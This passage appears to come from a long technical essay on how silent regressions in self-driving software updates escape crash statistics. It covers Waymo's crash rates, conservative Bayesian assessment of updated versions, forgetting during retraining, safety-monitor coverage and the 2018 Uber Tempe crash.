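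Counting only crashes that were the car's fault can leave out crashes that an update caused. If a new version brakes hard for shadows, drivers behind will hit it, and someone reading the crash report may well blame those drivers. Judging fault is also subjective. Jäger and colleagues attributed five of 21 driverless Waymo crashes to the car after reading reports that often left out important details, such as speed.

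Separating crashes by type avoids the question of blame but makes the counts very small. In Waymo's data, side-to-side crashes between vehicles that deployed an airbag went from one in the 220.6 million miles up to March to two in the next 50.7 million. The rate rose almost ninefold, but with only three crashes in all, at least two would fall in the final quarter by chance 9% of the time. Over the same two periods, cyclist injury crashes went from nine to none. Chance could explain both changes, though an engineer might attribute them to an update that improved one skill and damaged another.

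Checking every crash type in every city for a regression produces more false alarms. Waymo uses 11 crash types in five cities, which makes 55 combinations. Testing each at the 5% level could set off almost three false alarms per release, on average, even if nothing had changed. A stricter test would reduce the false alarms but increase the miles needed to catch a real regression. Testing only the total number of crashes avoids these extra false alarms but can hide a regression in one crash type or city.

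### Waymo's record against human drivers

Crash counts can still show whether Waymo's driving so far has been safer than that of human drivers, and the company has a very strong case that it has. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The figures below cover all crashes on surface streets, regardless of fault. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the 95% intervals use the exact Poisson method, as Waymo's do.

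| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 3 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) | 0.21 | −95% |

The top of each interval is far below the human rate, even allowing for uncertainty about the human figures. Waymo raises the injury benchmark to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, but without that correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

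Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They counted crashes that a reasonable person would have reported and compared them with police data from the same urban areas and years. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. The president of IIHS concluded in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

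The study is limited to about 50 million miles and ends in 2024. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that results vary by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin. The Austin result comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, so its interval runs from about 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. The study's figure for cyclists, 19% above the human rate, is based on three crashes. Waymo's later data show nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the benchmark rate.

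Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations about the comparison because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. The empty cars cannot explain the difference in airbag deployments, though, because a car's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in it. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than careful driving.

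These criticisms might change the size of the advantage, but they are unlikely to eliminate one this large. There is convincing evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

### Why the average does not test the latest version

Waymo's overall crash rate is an average of the rates of all its versions, weighted by the miles each one drove, so a new version can affect it only in proportion to its share of the miles. April to June 2026 contributed 19% of the total miles, and more than one version may have run during that quarter.

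Suppose Waymo's injury crash rate had doubled on 1 April and stayed there. The cars would have had about 72 injury crashes in the quarter instead of 27. Waymo's headline figure would have fallen from 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in March to 78% fewer in June. Few readers would have recognized that change as a regression, although anyone who looked at the quarter separately would have noticed it at once. As the fleet accumulates safe miles, a bad new version has less effect on the average.

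Separating the recent miles does not help much with crashes that cause serious or fatal injuries. There were no new ones in the quarter, but by the zero-crash bound, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.059 per million miles, more than four times the rate up to March.

Comparing the latest version with human drivers instead of with the previous version can rule out a collapse in safety within a week, but would usually miss a doubling of the injury rate. In a week of 4 million miles, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their average rate, fewer than three. A developer could decide to keep a version if it had eight or fewer. A version as dangerous as the average human driver would pass this test less than 4% of the time, but a version with double Waymo's usual injury rate would pass 90% of the time. Over nine weeks, the version with double the rate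 would cause about 24 extra injury crashes while remaining much safer than human drivers.

Outsiders may not know which miles belong to which version. When Jäger and colleagues analysed how often Waymo's supervised test cars handed back control because of software problems, they had no data on software versions and had to assume that all the cars ran the same one. Staged releases make it harder to match miles to versions, because two versions are on the road at once. The hardware also changes. In a letter to California's utilities regulator, Waymo notes that the state has approved another vehicle, now called the Ojai, for its driverless service. A count that covers both vehicles could rise or fall because of their sensors or brakes rather than the software.

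Driverless Future argues that updates are a reason for optimism because the developer can learn from each crash and send a fix to every car. This tends to lower the failure rate over time, and Waymo's record is consistent with that trend. But any single update can still make the cars worse, as the August 2025 release did.

Waymo acknowledges that its safety figures combine many software releases and that dividing the miles into smaller groups would reduce statistical power. It says it will be able to study shorter periods as the mileage grows. For now, it approves each version using its safety framework, then uses the crash record to check that the overall process is working.

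## Whether safe miles from an earlier version count for a later one

Few versions stay in use long enough to build up a convincing safety record of their own. A developer who restarted the count at every release would never reach the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The obvious remedy is to count earlier versions' miles too, on the grounds that the old version drove safely and the new one is at least as good.

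Engineers call this a proven-in-use argument, and other industries rely on similar ones. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, cite the US rule that lets a medical device onto the market more easily if it is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, is much stricter. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, say it accepts past operation only from an identical system in identical conditions. They think this wastes useful evidence, because small changes seldom make a system much worse. But Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, points out that guidelines that do accept such evidence don't specify how much weight to give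 it.

The weak point is the second premise, that the later version is at least as good as the earlier one. A silent regression makes this false without giving the developer any reason to doubt it. For example, the miles Waymo's cars drove before August 2025 could not have shown how the new prediction method would treat a stopped school bus. More miles from the earlier version strengthen only the first premise.

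### Conservative Bayesian inference

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before seeing the driving record. These probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor then revises them using the record. When the record contains few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a prior in every detail.

In conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London have done much to develop, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors fit those beliefs, so the assessor finds the one that is worst for the safety claim, updates it with the driving record, and reports the resulting confidence in the claim. Any other prior that fits the stated beliefs would give at least as much confidence.

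Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to the claim that a car's death rate is no higher than the human one, p = 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Their assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car is at least 100 times safer than that, with a rate of at most ε = p/100. The worst prior puts the 90% at ε, the highest rate that belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above p, where the car fails the claim by so little that its driving record is slow to expose it. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

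C = 0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

The assessor starts 90% confident (odds of 9 to 1) and needs 69 million death-free miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, to reach 95% (19 to 1). By the same formula, an assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million miles, and one who starts at 50% needs 273 million. Kalra and Paddock's classical figure is therefore roughly what an undecided assessor would require.

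The "100 times safer" figure has little effect on the required mileage. If the assessor believed only that the car was 20 times safer, the requirement would rise to 72 million miles. The requirement depends mostly on the 90%, which has to be justified by evidence other than road driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a safety monitor simple enough to verify by conventional methods.

### The price of doubting an update

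Suppose the developer replaces the old version after it has driven its 69 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues also include the assessor's confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old. They give the miles the new version must drive when φ is 100%, 99% and 80%, rounding the figure for 80% to about 170 million. The table uses their formula to fill in the values between.

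| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Death-free miles the new version must drive |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 73 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

If the assessor is certain that nothing got worse, every old mile counts in full. A 1% chance that something got worse requires another 19 million miles, and a 5% chance requires more miles than the old version needed. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 90% belief about the safety target applies only to the old version here. An assessor who could defend the same belief about the new version could ignore the old miles and start again with 69 million.

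Doubt about an update greatly reduces how much earlier safe miles count, because φ doesn't limit how bad a bad update can be. Littlewood and colleagues show this with a simpler case. Suppose the assessor knows the old system's tiny failure rate exactly and is 99% confident that the replacement is no worse. Before any testing, the replacement's worst-case expected probability of failing each time it has to act is still about 1 in 100, because the remaining 1% allows for a system that always fails.

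Safe miles from the old version can even lower confidence in the new one. The worst prior assigns the doubt to a case where the old version is nearly perfect and the new one narrowly fails the claim. A very long safe record makes this case more probable, because a nearly perfect old version would produce such a record. Salako and colleagues expect readers to have reasonable objections to this belief, but nothing their assessor has stated rules it out.

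Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the oddity with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be φ confident that the new version is no worse *whatever the old version's true failure rate is*. Old miles then never hurt, but their benefit has a ceiling. As the old miles grow without limit, the worst-case confidence in the new version approaches

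C = φe^(−εm) / (φe^(−εm) + (1 − φ)e^(−pm))

where m is the number of failure-free miles on the new version. When m is zero, this is simply φ. So even an endless safe record can't make the assessor more confident in an undriven update than in the statement that the update did no harm. If φ is 80%, reaching 95% confidence in the earlier claim about deaths still takes about 144 million miles on the new version.

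Some changes justify the stronger assumption. If a developer adds an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe stop, the new system's dangerous failures should be a subset of the old one's. The case is weaker for fixing a known fault, since fixes sometimes introduce new faults, and weaker still for retraining a network, which can change the car's behaviour in situations the developer didn't mean to affect. The updated planner in Li and colleagues' experiment failed a scene that its predecessor had passed, so its failures were not a subset. Keeping the same safety monitor doesn't justify the assumption either. Zhao and colleagues note that a monitor's chance of success depends on which errors the main software makes, and these vary from version to version.

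Salako and colleagues suggest estimating φ from how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. A driving fleet has little such history. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one release in a hundred does harm would take about 300 harmless releases in a row, or 25 years at one a month. The history is also biased, because silent regressions are recorded as harmless releases. A falling failure rate can't replace this history. Zhao and colleagues point out that a forecast based on the trend won't reflect a bad update until the next failure.

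The newest result covers an easier case, where the software stays fixed and only the driving conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. Their assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one. In their example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season replace about 120 from the new one, and the benefit levels off as old evidence accumulates. They leave software updates to future work.

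Safe miles from an earlier version are still useful evidence about a later one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, find that these miles help most soon after a change, when the new version has driven little. But at that point, the developer also knows least about whether the update did harm.

### Letting exposure grow with the record

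In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how much further a fleet can drive before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. They call that amount of driving the confidence horizon. In the simplest version of their method, the assessor states only the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If that probability is 92%, and the fleet must have a 95% chance of avoiding a mishap, the horizon is five times the mishap-free driving so far. A fleet of constant size that has had no mishaps for two months can therefore run for another ten. They call this bootstrapping because each safe period justifies a longer one.

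Adding vehicles uses up the horizon faster. In one of their examples, five vehicles run safely for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months, which gives a horizon of 600 vehicle-months. That would last the same five vehicles ten years, but if ten more vehicles join every month, the fleet uses it up in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months, which gives the operator more time to react.

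A new release undermines the method's predictions more than a growing fleet does, because the method assumes that the chance of failure stays constant. Suppose a fleet of constant size has driven safely for nine weeks, which gives it a horizon five times as long, or 45 weeks. If the developer then installs a new version, that horizon applies only to the version it replaced. The new version has no safe miles yet, so confidence in its first miles depends entirely on the prior belief, and a 92% chance of being fault-free falls short of the 95% requirement. Staged release limits how many cars are exposed during this period, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence.

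Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that when upgrades are frequent, their method applies only to the short periods between them. They argue that the earlier version's record could carry over if the developer convincingly showed that an update did not reduce safety, which again requires ruling out a regression. They had not yet worked out how to combine their method with the results on changed versions.

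The method also works poorly for large fleets on public roads. A single mishap destroys all the accumulated confidence, and even an acceptable car will eventually have one. If the true rate is one serious crash per 100 million miles, there is a 10% chance of a crash in the first 10 million miles, which Waymo's fleet covers in about two and a half weeks, and a 50% chance within 70 million, which it covers in about four months. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for vehicles with simple tasks in places such as mines and factories, and for the earliest trials on public roads.

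### Logs that record failures without their type

Even between updates, a cautious calculation can go wrong if a safety monitor's false alarms and misses are not recorded separately in the log. Salako and Muhammad (2026) compared assessors who knew which kind of failure had occurred with assessors who knew only that a failure had occurred. All the assessors used the worst prior consistent with their beliefs.

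The assessors were 90% confident beforehand that the monitor's chance of failure was at most about 1 in 10 billion decisions, and they needed 95% confidence in a chosen bound. Not knowing the type of failure made no difference as long as the monitor made no errors. Then it failed once, after about 900 billion correct decisions. Regaining 95% confidence took about 10 trillion further correct decisions for an assessor who knew the type of failure, and about a thousandth as many for one who didn't. With 4,000 cars each making ten decisions a second around the clock, the first assessor would need eight years and the second three days.

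The gap arises because a monitor can be very good overall and still have very different rates of false alarms and misses. Suppose the failure was a false alarm. The assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor that gives a false alarm only once in 10¹⁵ decisions and whose errors are nearly all misses. A false alarm so early is strong evidence against that monitor, and the worst prior gives that evidence as much weight as the beliefs allow. An assessor who sees only "one failure" has to treat it as an ordinary error, which even a good monitor makes now and then.

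The 10 trillion figure also depends on the assessor believing that neither type of error can be rarer than 1 in 10¹⁵. An assessor who sets a minimum only for the two combined has to allow for a good monitor that never gives false alarms. A single false alarm rules out that possibility, and no amount of later success then restores any confidence. Coarse data made an assessor who was trying to be cautious too optimistic. The direction of that error matters more than its size, because these targets are illustrative and far stricter than a test of one component would normally use.

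If an existing log shows, say, two failures of unknown type, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for two false alarms, for two misses and for one of each, then reporting the lowest. That can leave very little confidence, or none, so it is much better to record each failure's type in the first place.

### Priors and independence

One objection to this method is that the required mileage depends on what the assessor chooses to believe. Changing one prior belief from 90% to 10% raised the requirement from 69 million miles to 476 million, so a developer who wants to justify a release has a reason to choose 90%. Salako and colleagues call it "unethical and dangerous" to pick whichever form of prior belief gives the most favourable result. The method can't prevent this, but it makes the choice visible to regulators. A regulator who reads "99% confident that the update is no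 worse" can ask for the evidence and recalculate with 90%.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the caution in a conservative assessment is "relative, not absolute". The worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst prior for a bound on the death rate to calculate the expected death rate gives an answer that is too optimistic.

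A more serious objection is that all the mileages above depend on failures being independent, which they may not be. Salako and Muhammad (2026) tested a similar assumption about a monitor's decisions by letting the outcome of one decision affect the next. When the assessor had any doubt about independence, a growing run of successes first raised the worst-case confidence but eventually lowered it towards zero. A very long safe run may mean only that the car has stayed in easy conditions, such as a summer with few school buses.

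## How training can make a system worse without visible failures

How much an earlier version's safe miles are worth depends on how likely retraining is to do harm. Harm is hard to rule out because many driving skills share the same parameters, and training adjusts them all to reduce a single number, usually the average error over a set of recordings:

L = Σ wₛ × ℓₛ

where ℓₛ is the network's average error in slice s and wₛ is that slice's share of the training data. The expected harm, H, weights slices by exposure and severity instead, so an update can lower L and still raise H. Slices with little data are the most at risk.

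### Forgetting rare skills

If the new training data contain no examples of a situation, its weight in L is zero, and training can overwrite the network's skill in it without raising L. Researchers call this forgetting. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) points out that the usual measures, which track an old skill's score through later training, combine forgetting with backward transfer, the improvement of an old skill through new training. A steady score can therefore mean either that the skill didn't change or that backward transfer offset the forgetting.

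Li and colleagues measured how much damage a single update can do. They trained two planners on recordings of real traffic, one group of scenarios at a time, and tested the resulting versions in simulated drives. One planner, Diffusion Planner, started with an average driving score of 0.823 out of 1. In one run, they trained only small modules added to its network and did nothing to protect earlier skills. Its score was still about 0.79 after six groups, but fell to 0.318 after the seventh, labelled "stationary".

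The usual remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier data into each new round of training. With 512 examples from each earlier group, the planner finished at 0.828. But replay protects only what the developer has stored. When "stationary" came first, there was nothing to replay yet, and the planner collapsed anyway. The next update largely repaired the damage, so a developer who tested only the final version would have missed it, while a fleet that received every version would have driven with it. The updates also never included the high-speed group, and there the planner's average distance from the human driver's path rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres despite replay. (More than half of that rise came with the first update, when a technical change in how the researchers handled the network's parameters may have contributed.)

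New data can cause this even when they don't outnumber the old. When Li and colleagues cut every group to 10,000 examples, training on the "stationary" group still added 3.9 metres of path error on the other six groups, compared with 8.2 metres with the full data. They caution that their training recipe may be partly responsible for the collapse.

Other recent experiments found forgetting when training ran too long or used too narrow a set of examples. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), a comparison method repeatedly fine-tuned a planner on situations its own driving had led to. The score rose from 60.67 to 67.34 after two rounds, then fell to 63.58. In *MindDrive* (2025), a driving model improved over two passes of trial-and-error training, but further passes cut its success rate from 55% to 45%. Outside driving, *RECALL* (2026) reports that training robots only on newly collected recoveries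 from failure destroyed skills they already had, and that mixing in the old data preserved those skills.

Any reasonable test would catch collapses this large before release, but smaller losses are much harder to find. The update described earlier appeared to improve a planner slightly on 56 scenes, but on a larger set of 630 scenes the updated planner scored 0.829 and the deployed one scored 0.851. The researchers give no uncertainty interval for the 630-scene test. The 56-scene test had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the change was about 0.14 or more.

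### A better average that hides a worse slice

Retraining on old and new data together avoids most forgetting. When Li and colleagues did this, the planner reached 0.822 instead of falling to 0.318. Every slice has some weight in such training, but a rare one still has very little.

Suppose stopped school buses make up one in 10,000 training examples, and the network's error on them starts out the same as on everything else. An update that lowers the error on everything else by 1% will lower L even if the error on school buses rises a hundredfold. Collecting more data can make this worse, because doubling the training set with ordinary motorway driving halves the weight of school buses in L.

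*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a mixed result of this kind from a method designed to improve hard cases without forgetting. The researchers refined a strong driving system on its hardest cases and tested it on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of simulated routes with separate scores for five abilities.

| Ability | Success before refinement | Success after |
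|---|---|---|
| Merging | 58.75% | 53.33% |
| Overtaking | 57.77% | 61.25% |
| Emergency braking | 83.33% | 90.00% |
| Giving way | 40.00% | 50.00% |
| Traffic signs | 82.11% | 84.21% |
| Mean | 64.39% | 67.76% |

The mean weights all five abilities equally. It would fall only if merging had just over half of the weight and the other four abilities shared the rest equally. A car that spends most of its time merging into fast traffic might therefore still perform worse overall. However, the scores are coarse. Every system in the comparison has a giving-way score that is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten test routes, so the improvement in giving way may be one extra success. The loss in merging could also be due to chance.

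Sometimes the headline score doesn't measure the lost skill. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text, before and after fine-tuning on driving data. One model's score on traffic questions rose from 42.4 to 45.5 after fine-tuning, but its detection rate for noteworthy objects in 1,000 rare scenes, which gave half credit for vague mentions, fell from 55.2% to 41.3%. Mao and colleagues also fine-tuned six models themselves with a lighter method. The detection rate fell for all six, and only two improved on the questions.

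The original models had never driven a car, so these are not regressions between two versions on the road. A model may also steer around an object it fails to mention. But a developer who checked only the first model's results on the traffic questions would have recorded an improvement.

### Tuning against false alarms

Developers have good reason to penalise false alarms, as the earlier example of drifting plastic bags showed. Consider software that estimates the probability p that an obstacle is real. If driving into a real obstacle costs M and braking for a false one costs F, the car should brake when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

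p > F / (F + M)

If M is 1,000 times F, the car brakes for anything with at least a 0.1% chance of being real. If the developer then makes F, the penalty for needless braking, ten times larger, the threshold rises to about 1%, and the car no longer brakes for an obstacle it gives a 0.5% chance of being real. If its estimates are accurate, only one in 200 such obstacles is real. The ride becomes smoother immediately, but the car may not encounter a real one before the next update.

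A network that learns from rewards and penalties sets its own balance between caution and progress, and that balance can shift without anyone choosing to change it. When Liu and colleagues trained one of their systems on rewards and safety costs, with no human driving to imitate, it became more cautious. Its collision-avoidance score rose from 98.1 to 99.0, but its progress score fell from 81.8 to 80.9. Heavier rewards for progress or comfort could make a car less cautious.

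Uber's test fleet is the best-documented case of a developer limiting emergency braking to avoid false alarms. On 18 March 2018, one of its cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's final report, the software defined an emergency as a situation that required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber said it had added this "action suppression" because of concerns about false alarms.

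The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian because it wasn't designed to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each switch discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for a second. By then it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, as designed, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

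By a rough calculation, braking as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. Much of the remaining speed was due to the limit on how quickly braking could build up, which keeps the ride smooth. Under the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph.

According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, the NTSB instead gave the immediate cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and named Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Engineers also set the suppression rule by hand, so the case illustrates the trade-off rather than a regression that training introduced.

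The fleet's earlier crashes gave little warning of the danger. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months. In 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's, 25 times from behind. Uber's car was the striking vehicle only twice. Once it hit a bent bollard, and once an operator took over and steered into a parked car. With so many rear-end crashes, the record, if anything, suggested that the cars should brake less.

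Uber later removed the suppression and told investigators that false alarms had not increased. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, after restarting on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence of how the change would affect false alarms on the 45 mph road in Tempe.

### Collecting only the failures the system notices

A fleet records far more driving than anyone can review, so the developer has to choose which clips to train on. Typical triggers for selecting a clip are hard braking, a takeover by the driver or an uncertain prediction. If the system classifies a pedestrian as empty road with high confidence and the car passes a metre away from her, none of these triggers is set off.

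The learning system that Lai and colleagues built uses five models, each of which estimates how the car in a video moved. The spread of their estimates measures the uncertainty, and the system gives priority to the most uncertain examples when it fills the memory it rehearses from. This is a sensible way to find informative driving, but if all five models make the same mistake, their estimates agree and the example gets no priority.

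Liu and colleagues also use uncertainty, but they combine it with errors measured against labelled recordings, then train on the hardest 1% of cases. This can catch a confident mistake if the labels are right. But if an earlier version of the same network produced the labels, the labels may well leave out the same pedestrian the network misses now.

Human selection has a similar gap. Uber's operators could use a tablet to tag an unusual action by the car or an outside event, such as an encounter with a stopped school bus. But they could tag only what they noticed, and an operator sees nothing unusual when the car fails to detect someone who isn't in its way.

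The bias can also make progress look better than it is. In a hypothetical example, a car misses 1,000 objects a month, and its triggers catch 900 of those misses. Retraining on the 900 reduces misses of that kind to 90 a month, but the kind the triggers don't catch, which was absent from the new data, doubles from 100 to 200. The 90% drop in logged misses overstates the improvement, since total misses have fallen by 71%, to 290. The next round of retraining will start with only the 90 logged misses, leaving out the more than two thirds that the triggers didn't catch.

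### Errors that other safeguards absorb

A dangerous error leads to a crash only if nothing else prevents it. A safety monitor may brake, a supervising driver may take over, a remote assistant may correct the car's plan, or another road user may get out of the way. If the software makes *h* dangerous errors per million miles, and these interventions prevent a fraction *a* of them from causing a crash, the crash rate is *h* × (1 − *a*) per million miles.

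Safeguards greatly increase the driving needed to expose a regression through crash counts. Suppose an update doubles the dangerous errors from two to four per million miles, and the safeguards prevent 95% of them from causing crashes. Crashes then rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per million miles. Detecting that rise takes 180 million miles on each version, by the earlier formula for comparing two versions. Detecting the rise in errors directly would take nine million.

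An attentive human supervisor catches more of a system's mistakes than a distracted one. The operator in Tempe spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console where she had put her phone. With an attentive operator, the same car running the same software might not have crashed that night, and nobody outside Uber would then have heard of its braking rules.

A remote assistant can hide a car's errors only when the car asks for help. In the school-bus case of January 2026, Waymo's car asked, and the agent gave the wrong answer. If the agent had answered correctly, the car's request would have seemed routine. When other road users compensate for a car's errors, they leave even less evidence. If a child at a bus stop sees a car coming and waits, the car's violation may never reach the developer's records.

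Adding a safeguard can therefore make regressions harder to see while making the car safer. Uber switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking when its own software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, Uber changed its radars and left Volvo's system on. A later version of Uber's software could then get worse without crashing more, and Uber would have to count how often Volvo's system activated to detect the regression.

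### A better driver in a less safe car

These calculations treat the absorbed share as fixed, but an update can change it. For a safety monitor, this share is called coverage, the proportion of the main software's would-be crashes that the monitor prevents. Engineers would like to measure coverage once, then estimate each new version's crash rate by multiplying its error rate by the uncovered share. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that this estimate can be dangerously wrong.

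The researchers trained a neural network controller to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five checkpoints. The safety monitor was ordinary software that used lidar to track obstacles ahead and brake in time, and it stayed the same throughout. Each checkpoint drove 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random variations.

The researchers first ran every scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the controller's exact actions with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This showed whether the monitor would have prevented that crash. It also meant that a false alarm couldn't change the trip or cause a new crash.

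The controller generally improved with training, though not at every step. Checkpoints 2 and 5 were the best two without the monitor. With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road, their crash rates with the monitor switched on were

checkpoint 2: 0.69 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.1725 crashes per kilometre

checkpoint 5: 0.51 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.204 crashes per kilometre

The later controller crashed 26% less often by itself, but the car as a whole crashed 18% more often. The direction of these changes was the same at all four traffic levels.

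| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, checkpoint 2 → 5 | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor | Change with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 | +14% |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 | +18% |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 | +14% |

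An engineer who assumed that coverage had stayed at 0.75 would have predicted 0.51 × 0.25 = 0.1275 crashes per kilometre with vehicle traffic doubled, a 26% improvement. To offset the lower coverage, checkpoint 5 by itself would have needed at least 37.5% fewer crashes than checkpoint 2 by itself.

Over 1,000 kilometres of that traffic, checkpoint 2 would have 690 crashes without the monitor, which would prevent about 517 of them. Checkpoint 5 would have 510, of which the monitor would prevent 306. The crashes that the monitor couldn't prevent therefore rose from about 173 to 204, because training had removed many errors that the monitor could catch but added some that it couldn't. If training had only removed errors that the monitor was already catching, coverage would still have fallen, but the car would have been no less safe.

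The 18% figure is less certain than the fall in coverage. Each checkpoint had 600 runs at each level of traffic, with at most one crash per run, so a rise of that size is at best about 1.6 standard errors from zero. However, a rise at all four levels of traffic is harder to put down to chance. With the monitor on, checkpoint 5 was safer than checkpoint 4 at every level, so a developer who compared each version only with the one before would have seen an improvement and might have missed that the car was still worse than at checkpoint 2.

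Terrosi and colleagues stress that their simulated car was very unsafe. Even checkpoint 5 crashed roughly every two to three and a half kilometres without its monitor. They present the study as proof that the effect can occur and don't claim to show how common it is in real cars. A mature system makes different errors, and its monitor is likely to be far better than theirs. But the result does show that a safer controller doesn't always make a safer car.

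They conclude that developers need to assess the software and its monitor together after every change. Estimating a coverage of 0.75 to within 0.05 takes almost 300 would-be crashes, and a mature car that has one every million miles would need to drive almost 300 million miles to produce them. A simulator can produce them much faster, but the estimate will be wrong if the simulated failures differ from those the new version has on the road.

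## Attending to fewer objects

A new version of a self-driving system can respond to fewer of the people and vehicles around it and still drive smoothly for months, because most of them never enter its path. "Attending to fewer objects" can describe three different changes, and a test that detects one may miss another.

### Missed, dropped and ignored

A system misses an object if perception doesn't detect it. It drops an object if perception detects it but a later step removes it before planning. It ignores an object if the planner receives it but would produce the same plan without it.

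PlanT 2.0, a planner for the CARLA simulator (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), both drops and ignores objects. It reads a list of objects from the simulator instead of camera images, so missed detections can't be the cause. The list includes pedestrians only while they are moving, to prevent a deadlock in which the car and a simulated pedestrian wait for each other. The system therefore drops anyone standing still at the kerb. Uber's software in Tempe had a partial version of this fault, because it kept discarding the record of the woman's movement.

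PlanT 2.0 also ignores some of the objects on its list. When the researchers removed the cones from a roadworks scene but left the warning sign, the planner no longer steered around the obstruction. When they turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees, as if it had begun to pull out around an obstacle, the planner raised its planned speed to normal despite oncoming traffic. It had learned from a rule-based driver that pulled out only when the road was clear, so in its training data the road was always clear when the car was turned.

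An end-to-end network may have no list of objects to inspect. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines missed and ignored hazards without relying on such a list. A hazard is available if a simple classifier can recover it from the network's internal representation of the images. It has action authority if changing only the hazard changes the plan. A hazard is missed if it isn't available, and ignored if it is available but has too little action authority.

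### Neglect that does no harm

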